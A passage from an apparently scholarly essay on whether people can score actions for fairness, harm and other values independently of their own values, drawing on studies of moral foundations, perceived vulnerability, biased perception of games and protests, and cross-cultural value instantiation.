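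Perhaps "fairness" is too broad a heading. If we replace it with several narrower dimensions, everyone may give the same score on each one. Carol and Dan would then differ only in how much weight they give each dimension. The table of dollars at the start of this section already works this way.

In the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Atari and colleagues divide fairness into equality, which covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers intuitions about rewarding people in proportion to their merit or contribution. They tested 116 statements in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, kept 50 for a study of 3,902 people in 19 populations, and included 36 in the final questionnaire. They found that equality and proportionality are distinct foundations. A person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality, so the two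 are not opposite ends of one scale. *All Things Being Equal* (Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that proportionality and equity were distinct from the five original foundations in two American samples of 1,499 people each.

One early statement was that lawmakers should above all ensure that "everyone is treated fairly". Atari and colleagues noted that this statement did not clearly belong to equality or to proportionality. We would expect this if "fairly" expresses the shared concept, and equality and proportionality are two conceptions of it.

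But the questionnaire supports only part of the reply. Like the original, it measures how much people care about a value, not which actions they think satisfy it. People who agree on the heading "proportionality" might still disagree about how proportional a given division is.

To see the difficulty, suppose Adam stuffed 400 envelopes in his 8 hours and Bill stuffed 240 in his 3, and that Adam spent half his time on the phone. All three of the following divisions are proportional:

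| Pay in proportion to | Adam | Bill | Adam's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours present | 8 | 3 | $72.73 |
| Envelopes stuffed | 400 | 240 | $62.50 |
| Hours actually worked | 4 | 3 | $57.14 |

The phrase "merit or contribution" doesn't specify which row an annotator should use. Under Konow's principle, the annotator must also decide which contributions people can control, because he thinks pay should follow only those. If Bill was faster because Adam has an injured hand, the principle implies that the number of envelopes should not count against Adam. Among the Norwegian students, liberal egalitarians divided the pot in proportion to what players invested, while libertarians divided it in proportion to what players earned. A single dimension of proportionality would group these rival ideals together.

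Equality also has competing standards. The lottery gave the two online workers an equal chance but an unequal outcome, so a spectator who lets the result stand and one who splits the $6 can both say they treated the workers equally.

Statistics can't settle how finely to divide values either. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers to the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire from samples totalling 11,496 people. In their best-fitting model, fairness remained a single factor, while loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity separated from sanctity. Such an analysis can find only divisions that the questionnaire's statements bring out, so if no statement distinguishes effort from output, a larger sample won't separate them.

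Splitting fairness into narrower standards ends at ones as precise as "dollars away from pay by hours present". Everyone who knows the facts can score these the same way, and a team that fixes its list of standards beforehand also avoids the objection that enough dimensions will fit any data. But the disagreement about what is fair then becomes a disagreement about how much weight to give each standard. On this account, Carol and Dan never disagreed about fairness, since she just values pay by hours and he values equal shares.

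They would probably not accept that description. Dan thinks an employer who gives Bill $27 has treated him unfairly, and that Carol is mistaken to deny it. He doesn't regard equal shares as a personal priority competing with hers. People can be wrong about what they are disputing, as James's campers were, but the campers lost interest once they saw the two meanings, whereas Carol and Dan would still disagree about whether Adam has a complaint.

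The split model also gives the wrong result when someone changes her mind about what fairness requires. Suppose Carol gives fairness a weight of 2 and thinks it requires pay by hours. In the split model, she has a weight of 2 on pay by hours and 0 on equal shares. Then Dan convinces her that equal shares are fair instead. Her weights become 0 and 2, as if she had given up one value and adopted another, though she cares about fairness as much as before. An analyst could recover the constant 2 by adding up her weights on all the standards that are readings of fairness, but he would need to know which standards those are, and that would bring back the dimension he had split.

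## Harm and care, and whether values shape what people see

Scores for care seem to depend more on plain facts than scores for any other dimension, because people violate care mainly by harming someone. A doctor can count broken ribs without first choosing a standard, as someone judging how unfair a division is would have to do. But to score an act for harm, an annotator still has to judge what happened, who or what it could harm, and whether it did, and people's values could affect each of these judgments.

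### Who is vulnerable

In the American debate about immigration, one side talks about families suffering in detention and the other about drug cartels. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that such disputes are largely about who can be a victim. They use the term "assumption of vulnerability" for a person's belief about how susceptible someone or something is to harm, mistreatment and victimization. Participants rated each target from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("completely vulnerable") on three statements, one each for harm, mistreatment and victimization. The project included 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at Buffalo (2026).

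Clear cases of high and low vulnerability are easy to tell apart. In a pilot study, 139 Americans rated the vulnerability of an orphan girl, a child with Down's syndrome and a newborn puppy at 4.02 on average, and that of a chief executive, a professional wrestler and an accountant at 2.12. The gap was 2.4 standard deviations. People disagree more about politically charged targets. The table gives results from 932 Americans and a second sample of 1,832 religious Americans. A negative correlation means that conservatives saw less vulnerability than liberals did.

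| Targets | Average rating, first sample | Correlation with conservatism, first sample | Correlation with conservatism, religious sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

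Another 381 people rated the vulnerability of twenty targets, including frogs, nuns, dictators and four-week-old fetuses, and how immoral it would be to hurt each one. Conservatives saw more vulnerability in fetuses, God and corporations, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.41. Liberals saw more in animals, robots, criminals, teachers and civil rights leaders, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.28 in the other direction. People on both sides objected more to hurting targets they thought were more vulnerable, and the strength of this relationship did not differ significantly between them. If that strength is a rough measure of how much weight people give harm, liberals and conservatives weighted harm similarly but scored it differently, whereas the separation assumption predicts similar scores and different weights.

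Differences in how people rate vulnerability explain only part of their political disagreement. Womick and colleagues asked 400 people about six disputes, including the long detention of immigrants, the burning of an American flag and a florist's refusal to work for a gay couple. Controlling for vulnerability ratings reduced the effect of political outlook on people's verdicts by a third or slightly more. The rest could come from how much weight people give to vulnerability, from other dimensions or from loyalty to a side.

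Conservatives don't seem to be avoiding the ends of the rating scale, as Judge D did with fairness. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even people at the two political extremes rank immigrants and transgender people above police officers and chief executives, but disagree about the size of the gap. A habit of giving middling answers could produce that pattern. But in a study of 396 people, liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings to a newborn baby and a five-year-old at one end of the scale, and to a frying pan and a block of concrete at the other. People who avoided extreme answers would have rated the baby lower and the concrete higher. Conservatives differed only on the flag and the Bible, where the correlation was 0.41.

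The wording of the statements is a more serious problem. Mistreating people means treating them badly or wrongly, so someone who thinks it is right to detain illegal immigrants has a reason to deny that detention mistreats them. That person's vulnerability rating would then restate the moral judgment it is supposed to explain. Womick and colleagues make a similar criticism of Moral Foundations Theory. They say its questionnaire uses people's judgments about sex and religion to explain their judgments about sex and religion. They argue that assumptions of vulnerability avoid this problem because being easy to hurt is neither moral nor immoral. That is true of the statement about harm, but they average it with the statements about mistreatment and victimization.

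"Especially vulnerable" also has two readings. An attack would hurt a chief executive as much as a farm worker, but the executive is less likely to be attacked. Womick and colleagues suggest that conservatives stress what anyone would suffer if attacked, while liberals stress which groups are more likely to suffer. If so, the two sides apply different standards of vulnerability, much as Carol and Dan apply different standards of fairness, and both can be right about how vulnerable the executive is.

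On one philosophical account, vulnerability affects only the score. *Vulnerability as a normative concept* discusses Robert Goodin, who holds that we owe special consideration to those most vulnerable to our choices. He wants us to notice that our choices affect them more than they affect other people, not to give their interests extra weight. A $100 rent increase does more damage to a tenant with no savings than to a rich one, even if we care about both equally.

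### The moral circle

In psychology and philosophy, a person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests she takes into account. The phrase owes much to Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In *Moral expansiveness* (2016), Crimston and colleagues measured people's moral circles by asking them to place 30 entities, from relatives to mountains, in an inner circle, in an outer circle, on the fringes of moral concern, or outside it. People varied widely in how far out they drew the boundary.

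Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, linked this variation to politics in seven studies. Liberals leaned more than conservatives towards the world over the nation and towards friends over family. In one task, participants divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, from immediate family to all things in existence, and liberals gave a larger share to non-humans than conservatives did.

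This kind of task can't separate how much harm a person sees from how much weight he gives it. A man who gives no units to trees may think that trees can't be wronged, or he may think that felling a tree does it a real but small harm and that his children need the units more. The fixed budget encourages the second kind of reasoning. Waytz and colleagues also ran a version without the fixed total and again found a political difference, so competition for units doesn't fully explain it.

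The boundary can also depend on how the question is asked. Simon Laham reported in *Expanding the moral circle* (2009) that people drew a larger circle when they crossed out entities that deserve no moral regard than when they picked out those that do. Presumably most people find many entities borderline and leave them in whichever group they started in. An annotator who crosses out non-victims from a list of possible victims may therefore record more harm than one with the same values who starts with a blank page.

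### Wrongs without victims

Two people who agree on who can suffer harm may still disagree about whether an offensive act harms anyone. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to present offensive acts that harm no one. They read stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. In another, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In a third, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but he doesn't, because he is busy.

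Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, called them morally wrong. Among these participants, the feelings a story aroused predicted condemnation better than beliefs about harm did. Haidt and his colleagues concluded that people can judge an act morally wrong without thinking it hurts anyone, and this conclusion became one of the main supports for Moral Foundations Theory.

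However, many participants did not accept that the stories were harmless. Haidt reports in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that people claimed there was a victim in 38 per cent of the 1,620 times they heard such a story. They said, for example, that the family would get sick from the dog meat. He thinks they invented these victims. On his account, people condemned the act at once, then searched for a reason, and kept condemning the act after an interviewer had refuted that reason.

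Gray, Schein and Ward interpret such answers differently in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). Across five studies, people saw victims in supposedly victimless wrongs, and thinking about those wrongs brought ideas of harm to mind and made other people's suffering seem greater. Participants under time pressure saw more victims than those who could take their time. They should have seen fewer if they were deliberately searching for excuses.

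The time pressure counts against a slow search, but people may also rationalize quickly, or say "victim" in a hurry when they only mean that something is wrong. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) studied the best-known harmless wrong, a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. They report that many people who condemned the pair did not believe the story's assurances. Readers who know how such affairs usually turn out have some reason to doubt that this one went well.

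A risky act can also be wrong even if it causes no harm. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the siblings to a pair who play Russian roulette with a loaded gun and come away unhurt and in high spirits. Hardly anyone would call that game harmless in the sense that matters for judging it. An annotator therefore needs to know whether to score the harm an act did or the harm it risked, because the siblings and the roulette players get quite different scores under the two instructions.

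The researchers also made a judgment in treating the story about the grave as harmless, because it is harmless only if the son cannot harm his mother after her death. Some of the Brazilian participants may have thought that he could, and nothing in the story proves them wrong. Anyone who labels the set "harmless wrongs" is already applying a particular view of who can be harmed.

### One dimension or several

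The dispute between Haidt and Gray grew into a broader one about moral disagreement. Gray and his colleagues defend the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they perceive an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (someone or something on the receiving end). On this theory, disrespect for the flag, sex between siblings and insults to God seem wrong to people who see damage in them. Gray and his colleagues do not claim that everyone sees the same damage.

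Moral foundations theorists think that moral judgment has several dimensions and, as *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes, that liberals and conservatives weight them differently. On this view, both sides can see flag burning as a disloyal act that injures nobody, but conservatives mind the disloyalty more. Dyadic theorists would expect both sides to mind harm about equally, but conservatives to see more harm in flag burning. The separation assumption fits the first account well and conflicts with the second.

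Womick and colleagues offer the flag as evidence for the dyadic side. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more "alive" than liberals did, with a correlation of 0.33. But the average rating for these objects was 1.40 on a scale that starts at 1, compared with 1.06 for the frying pan and the concrete and 4.86 for the children. Some people may well sense something living in a flag, but a rating this low is weak evidence that people who condemn flag-burning usually think of the flag itself as injured. Some of them may have meant that the country or its soldiers were the victims.

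The dyadic theory also becomes hard to test if any damage to anything can count as harm. A theorist who answers every apparent counterexample by finding another victim, such as the soul, the family or the social order, is much like the analyst who added a private dimension for every judge. Womick and colleagues partly avoid this by asking people about named targets before using the ratings to predict verdicts. With political outlook and moral foundations already in the model, vulnerability ratings explained a further 10 per cent of the variance in verdicts on environmental cases, 5 per cent for cases about marginalized groups, 4 per cent for religious cases and 2 per cent for cases about the powerful. These gains are modest and compatible with both theories.

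*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes a view on which everyone understands defilement but people differ about what defiles. Conservatives might say certain sexual acts do, and liberals might say pollution does. Someone who holds this view keeps purity as a dimension but doesn't expect people to agree on how actions score on it. So how many dimensions there are and whether people share scores on them are separate questions, though the two camps tend to answer them together.

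Judgments of loyalty and authority may depend on the judge's values as much as judgments of harm do. In 2016, the American football player Colin Kaepernick began kneeling during the national anthem to protest against police violence. Richardson and Conway (2022), in *Standing up or giving up*, describe how he presented the gesture as opposition to harm and injustice while critics saw disloyalty and disrespect. They treat this as one act that people evaluate through different moral concerns, and they propose that the moral foundations people endorse partly explain political differences over protests. But Kaepernick did not concede that he was being disloyal for a good cause. He had switched from sitting to kneeling, after talking to a former soldier, to show respect. He and his critics disagreed about how loyal the gesture was, regardless of how much weight they gave to loyalty.

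In a weighted sum, people score an act for harm and then reach a verdict. Haidt thinks that people often condemn an act first and identify a victim afterwards, and Gray's experiments also suggest that judging an act wrong leads people to see suffering in it. If either is right, an annotator who disapproves of an act will tend to record more harm than one who doesn't, and the score will partly reflect the annotator's verdict before anyone applies a weight.

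### A game and a protest

Perhaps annotators would agree if they stuck to what they could see. In November 1951, Dartmouth and Princeton played a rough game of American football in which Princeton's star player left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player broke a leg. Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed a film of it to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students and asked them to note every infraction of the rules. *They Saw a Game* (1954) gives these averages:

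| Viewers | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups agreed almost perfectly about Princeton's conduct, but Princeton students counted more than twice as many Dartmouth fouls as Dartmouth students did. The table doesn't show which group was biased, since Princeton students may have invented fouls or Dartmouth students may have overlooked them. The students were also not randomly assigned to their colleges, and by the time they watched the film, both student newspapers had been arguing about the game for weeks.

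Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), dealt with that weakness by varying what viewers believed the protest was about. They asked 202 American adults to act as jurors in a case where demonstrators were suing the police for breaking up their protest. The jurors watched a video and decided whether the demonstrators had obstructed, intimidated or threatened anyone. A randomly chosen half believed the demonstrators were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the rule that barred openly gay people from serving. Kahan explains in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”* that the footage came from a counterdemonstration against the Westboro Baptist Church, and that a pretest with judges and lawyers had confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

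The researchers sorted jurors by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table gives the percentage of each group who saw the demonstrators blocking pedestrians.

| Jurors' outlook | Saw blocking at the abortion clinic | Saw blocking at the recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
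| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |

All the jurors watched the same people on the same pavement. If the jurors were spread evenly across the groups, each percentage is based on only about 25 people and could easily be off by ten points. The shifts of 35 and 31 points in the first and last rows are too large to be chance, but either of the 21-point shifts alone could be. Answers about whether the demonstrators "screamed in the face" of pedestrians followed a similar pattern.

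It is less certain that the jurors' values changed what they saw. "Blocking" is a vague word. If a pedestrian had to step around a man with a placard, a juror who disliked the placard might call that blocking and one who liked it might not, although both saw her step around him. Jurors may also have answered to help the side they favoured. Schaffner and Luks demonstrated this kind of answer in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). They showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which contained more people. The answer was obvious, yet 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of non-voters. Probably not all of the Trump voters who chose that picture saw more people in it.

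People's verdicts on protests can also depend on the cause even when they are told what the protesters did. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) gave 2,776 people written descriptions of protest actions, such as blocking a road, and asked which were acceptable. Progressives accepted more of the actions when they shared the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more tolerant of protesters who wanted to restrict abortion than of those who opposed restrictions, but they rejected protests for and against defunding the police equally. The study doesn't repeat Kahan's experiment, but it suggests how some of his jurors could have started from a verdict and adjusted their view of the facts to match.

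Training may protect people from this. In a later study, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan and his colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural outlook, and the students' answers did so slightly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not, although the judges were as divided as anyone over issues such as climate change. Participants were interpreting statutes rather than watching a video, so the result may not apply to what people see. But it makes it less likely that values always determine how people apply rules.

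### Consequences and intentions

People also have to estimate harms that can't be observed. Liu and Ditto (2013) found in *What Dilemma?* that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it, both in invented dilemmas and in real disputes such as the one over capital punishment. An act's morality and its consequences are logically separate questions, since someone can think that executions are wrong and also that they deter murderers.

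Moral condemnation of an act could correlate with expecting bad results because the expectation leads people to condemn it. To test whether moral opinions also affect expectations, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay on whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. Readers' beliefs about its costs and benefits shifted along with their moral opinions, even though the essays gave no information about either. An annotator who scores an execution for harm has to judge its effects, so the annotator's moral opinion may influence the score.

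Dyadic theorists include intention in their account of harm, but intention is no easier to annotate independently of values. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company's board. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the environment is harmed. Of the people who heard this version, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent said he helped the environment intentionally, although he was equally indifferent to it in both versions.

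The result is one of the most reliable in the field. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, replicated it with nearly 8,000 people and found a larger effect than the original study had. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks that moral considerations are part of how people understand intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that the effect comes from tact in conversation, since people say "intentionally" to avoid sounding as if they are excusing the chairman.

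Either explanation is a problem for someone who wants neutral scores. Whether a person calls the side effect intentional seems to depend on whether she thinks it is bad. Suppose the programme drains a swamp, which a conservationist regrets and a farmer welcomes. Although both hear the same words from the chairman, we should expect the conservationist to be more likely to say he drained it on purpose. This is a small extrapolation from Knobe's experiment, which varied the outcome but not the listener.

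### Errors of fact

A defender of the separation assumption can accept nearly all of this. The demonstrators either stood in the pedestrians' way or did not, and measurement could have settled which. If Princeton's students counted 9.8 fouls and there were six, they made a mistake, just as Carol or Dan did when they disagreed about Adam's hours. On this defence, an act still has a score even when biased observers misread it.

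The defence succeeds for the second premise, that the facts of an action fix its score. On this defence, the third premise, that an annotator can read the score without drawing on his own values, fails at least for annotators who care about the outcome. This is a practical problem, and a team could address it by cutting the placards out of the video, so that annotators don't know what the protest is about, or by hiring annotators from a college that didn't play. These remedies make sense only if there is a true count to recover.

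A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing research does not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect on it. There is presumably a true answer, but an annotator who must write down a number today has to guess, and Liu and Ditto's results suggest that the guess will lean toward whatever supports the annotator's moral view of capital punishment. Recording the effect as unknown would be more accurate, but few annotation schemes allow it.

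### A fetus, a reef and a dead mother

The defence works only if the observers got a neutral fact wrong, and for some possible victims there may be no such fact. Two doctors can agree on every detail of how a four-week-old fetus develops, including that it cannot yet feel anything. One holds that only a being with experiences has interests, so nothing can harm this fetus. The other follows the philosopher Don Marquis, who argued in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) that killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future, and that a fetus has such a future. More medical information would not settle their disagreement over whether abortion harms the fetus.

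Biologists can likewise measure how much of a coral reef has died. Singer, who ties interests to the capacity to suffer, would count the harm to the fish and to the people who live from fishing. The ecologist Aldo Leopold thought that the integrity and stability of a natural community matter in their own right, so his followers would also count the damage to the reef itself. Harm to the dead is the clearest case, because no future discovery about their feelings could change anything. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, since we no longer exist once it comes. Joel Feinberg answered in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of our interests, such as the interest in a good name, outlive us and that people can set them back after we have died. The son who neglects his mother's grave therefore harms nobody on Epicurus's view, but on Feinberg's he may harm the woman who asked for the promise.

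There might still be a right answer. If Marquis is correct, the doctor who sees no harm is mistaken, and disagreement alone doesn't refute Marquis. But the doctor's mistake would be philosophical, and the remedies that work in the football case would not correct it. A team cannot recruit annotators with no view on whether a fetus counts, because anyone who rates the harm of an abortion takes a view on that question.

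We can write the problem as a formula. Let d_p(a) be the damage that action a does to party p, and let c_ip be how far observer i thinks that damage to p counts as harm:

harm_i(a) = Σ_p c_ip × d_p(a)

Suppose a town can build a road through a forest by felling 400 trees, or along a cliff, where two workers will be injured. Ruth thinks felling a tree is a hundredth as bad as injuring a worker, and Omar doesn't think it's bad at all.

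| Route | Trees felled | Workers injured | Harm according to Ruth | Harm according to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 400 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cliff | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ruth and Omar agree on the numbers of trees and workers, but they rank the routes' harm in opposite orders. Changing the weight on harm cannot turn one ranking into the other, as long as the weight stays positive.

One could reply by splitting harm, as one can split fairness, so that c_ip becomes a weight and Omar gives harm to trees a weight of zero. The arithmetic is the same, but Omar would reject the description, as Dan did with equal shares. Omar thinks that felling a tree harms nobody, not that it does harm he doesn't care about.

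Changing Omar's beliefs could show whether his zero was a score or a weight. If someone convinced him that trees feel pain and he then began to object to the forest route, the zero was a score that rested on a belief about trees. If he was convinced and still didn't care, it was a weight. Womick and colleagues ran a somewhat similar experiment with 506 people, who read about a rich executive refusing to give money to a homeless person. Dolan reports that participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less immoral, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more immoral. Beliefs about vulnerability may have produced the change, but writing about someone's troubles for a few minutes can also make people care more about that person, which would be a change in weight.

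The test would not work on every disagreement. Ruth may already agree with Omar that trees feel nothing and still count damage to them as harm, and then he has no fact to offer her. They can still share the part of a harm score that both can count, 400 trees and two workers, provided that someone without a stake does the counting. They may not agree on the list of parties whose damage counts as harm. An annotator who labels the cliff route "harm" and leaves the forest route blank has used Omar's list, but Ruth cannot tell that from the label.

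## Which actions count as expressing which values in different cultures

Ruth and Omar disagreed about whether felling a tree does harm, but they agreed on what felling a tree is. People from different cultures may not agree even on what a given action is. Gestalt psychologists held that the meaning of a thing depends on the whole in which people perceive it. One of them, Karl Duncker, argued in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939) that when two societies judge the same outward act differently, they are often judging different objects, because the act means something different in each.

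One of Duncker's examples is usury. In biblical times it was a sin to charge interest on a loan, and today banks do it openly. As Ragsdale retells it in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker's explanation is that loans have changed. People once borrowed mainly out of desperate need, whereas under capitalism they borrow to make a profit, and it seems fitting for the lender to get a share. A widow who borrows grain after a failed harvest gets poorer by paying interest. A baker who borrows $1,000 for an oven and earns an extra $300 with it can pay $50 in interest and still come out ahead. Duncker saw "two different meanings of money-lending" here, each with its own valuation.

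Solomon Asch developed the argument in *Social Psychology* (1952). He took the essential claim of ethical relativism to be that people can evaluate the identical situation in opposite ways, and he doubted that the situations were identical. Duncker's own hypothesis was an "invariant relation between meaning and value", so that people who understand an act the same way will also value it the same way. This hypothesis goes further than the separation assumption, because it leaves no disagreement for personal weights to explain.

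The Bible shows how hard the hypothesis is to test. Deuteronomy forbids Israelites to charge one another interest but lets them charge foreigners. Foreigners may have borrowed mostly for trade, as Duncker's explanation would suggest, or the lawgivers may have cared less about foreigners, which would be a difference in weight.

Duncker's argument can be tested only if an act's meaning excludes the judge's evaluation of it. Otherwise, two people who evaluate an act differently will always be judging different objects. The purpose of a loan is a fact that anyone can check. But Ragsdale applies the argument to abortion, where the two sides disagree about whether the fetus is fully human, and that is at least partly a moral question.

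Ragsdale found that people can also mean different things by the name of a value. In the Rokeach Value Survey, respondents rank words such as "equality" by personal importance, and Schwartz's cross-cultural research used a modified form of it. When Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had ranked, one person who put equality first meant something far different by it than another who put it last. Some apparent differences in how important people consider a value may therefore be differences in what they mean by the word.

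### Captive birds

If Duncker is right, a moral disagreement should disappear once both sides understand the act in the same way. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that would remain even then. Published ethnographies seldom recorded the factual and religious beliefs behind a custom, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and reported it in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

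Brandt's best-known case concerns Hopi children who caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. "Nobody objects to this," an informant told him. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain the difference from white American attitudes, but his informants did not think that animals are unable to feel pain or that an afterlife rewards them for their suffering. He concluded that the two groups had the same beliefs about the birds but a "basic difference of attitude". John Doris and his co-authors discuss the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*.

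Michele Moody-Adams (1997) objected that every practice has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both sides of a moral disagreement are talking about the same thing. Doris and his co-authors reply that this objection would also prevent those who think moral disagreement is shallow from appealing to fieldwork. They consider her too pessimistic about what careful interviews can establish. Their criticism seems fair, although Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about.

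People who share a country and a language can still judge the same action differently. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. This difference is hard to explain by any fact about the fight that only southerners knew.

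Even if Brandt is right, his result doesn't show whether scores are shared. Hopi adults might have agreed that the game was cruel but not minded much, in which case their scores matched those of white Americans and their weights differed. Or they might have thought that a bird's pain does not make a game cruel, in which case their scores differed. Both possibilities are compatible with believing that birds feel pain.

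### Differences of vision

Brandt asked whether people who share the facts can still judge differently. Iris Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist, doubted that we can always separate the facts from the judgment. In *Vision and Choice in Morality* (1956), she attacked the view that a moral agent first establishes the facts and then chooses. She thought moral differences often look less like different choices made on the same facts and more like differences of vision, and she called such a difference "a total difference of Gestalt". Cooper and Lawson-Frost explain in *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision* that, for her, morality includes how we see the world as well as how we act.

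Murdoch's best-known illustration is in a later essay, *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review. A mother-in-law considers her son's wife vulgar, noisy and childish. She suspects she is being snobbish and jealous, so she looks again, and comes to see the young woman as spontaneous, lively and youthful. Murdoch stipulates that the mother-in-law behaves impeccably throughout, and that the young woman may have emigrated or died, so nothing the young woman does can explain the mother-in-law's change of view.

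Suppose the mother-in-law had scored the young woman's loud laugh for respect before and after she came to see her differently. Her scores would differ even though the laugh was the same and she valued respect as much as ever. She also didn't learn a new fact of the kind Duncker relied on. A stranger could find out what a loan was for, but we need words like "spontaneous", which are already evaluative, to explain what the mother-in-law now sees.

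Duncker and Murdoch both thought that people can see the same act in different ways. Duncker looked for common principles underneath these differences, while Murdoch thought that moral philosophy "should remain at the level of differences" (quoted in Banicki 2023) and should not look for a single form behind them.

### Naming an action and recognizing one

Psychologists have since used surveys to study the link between actions and values. A value instantiation is a concrete action that people see as expressing an abstract value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most other European countries, people who value equality more also tend to favour gender equality, but in Turkey the correlation is slightly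 negative.

In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value matters and what people do in them. Each participant answered for four of the study's 23 values. Sixty-two per cent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians. Fifty-seven per cent of the British mentioned art when describing creativity, compared with 6 per cent of the Indians. Some Brazilians associated family security with electric fences, and Brazilians tended to understand social power as social responsibility.

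If people name the actions they think serve a value best, these answers count against shared scores, because binning rubbish would score high for protecting the environment in one country and low in another. Only two gaps between countries reached 50 percentage points, however, and answers varied more within countries than between them. This does little to support the separation assumption, which is about individuals as well as nations. Most examples came from fewer than half of the participants in any country, and in India no example reached half.

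However, people may fail to name an action they would score highly. The Indian students hardly mentioned saving water, although they lived in a region where people do it every day. Hanel and colleagues suggest that the students may have found it too obvious to mention, or thought of it as a necessity rather than as care for the environment. Many Indian answers were also short or hard to interpret, and the researchers left India out of their second study.

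In that study, participants started from the action, as an annotator does. Hanel and colleagues gave 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom 138 actions (137 in the United Kingdom), most of them from the first study. For each action they saw, students chose the most suitable of six values or answered "don't know". The researchers counted an action as correctly matched if students chose the value it came from significantly more often than any other answer.

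| Where people had mainly named the action | Matched by Brazilians | Matched by British |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37 of 57 | 37 of 56 |
| United Kingdom | 34 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Both countries | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Neither (mostly added by the researchers) | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| All actions | 94 of 138 | 110 of 137 |

British students matched the Brazilian examples to values as often as Brazilians did. For instance, they recognized saving water as protecting the environment, although few British participants had thought of it. This is evidence for shared scores, because it suggests that people in the two countries differ more in which actions come to mind than in which value they think an action serves.

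The evidence is weaker for the British examples, which Brazilians matched correctly 74 per cent of the time and the British 98 per cent. Hanel and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but their test compares the counts of correct matches, 34 and 45, without accounting for the maximum of 46. A test of the two proportions shows that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand times. The task was also fairly easy, because the researchers picked the five wrong values at random. Participants only had to choose the value that fits best, so two students who both match "making sure the lights are off" to protecting the environment may still disagree about how much good it does.

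For five actions, the countries' answers were at least 50 points apart:

| Action | Value chosen | Brazilians | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure | 84% | 25% |
| Keeping a good work-life balance | Success | 73% | 12% |
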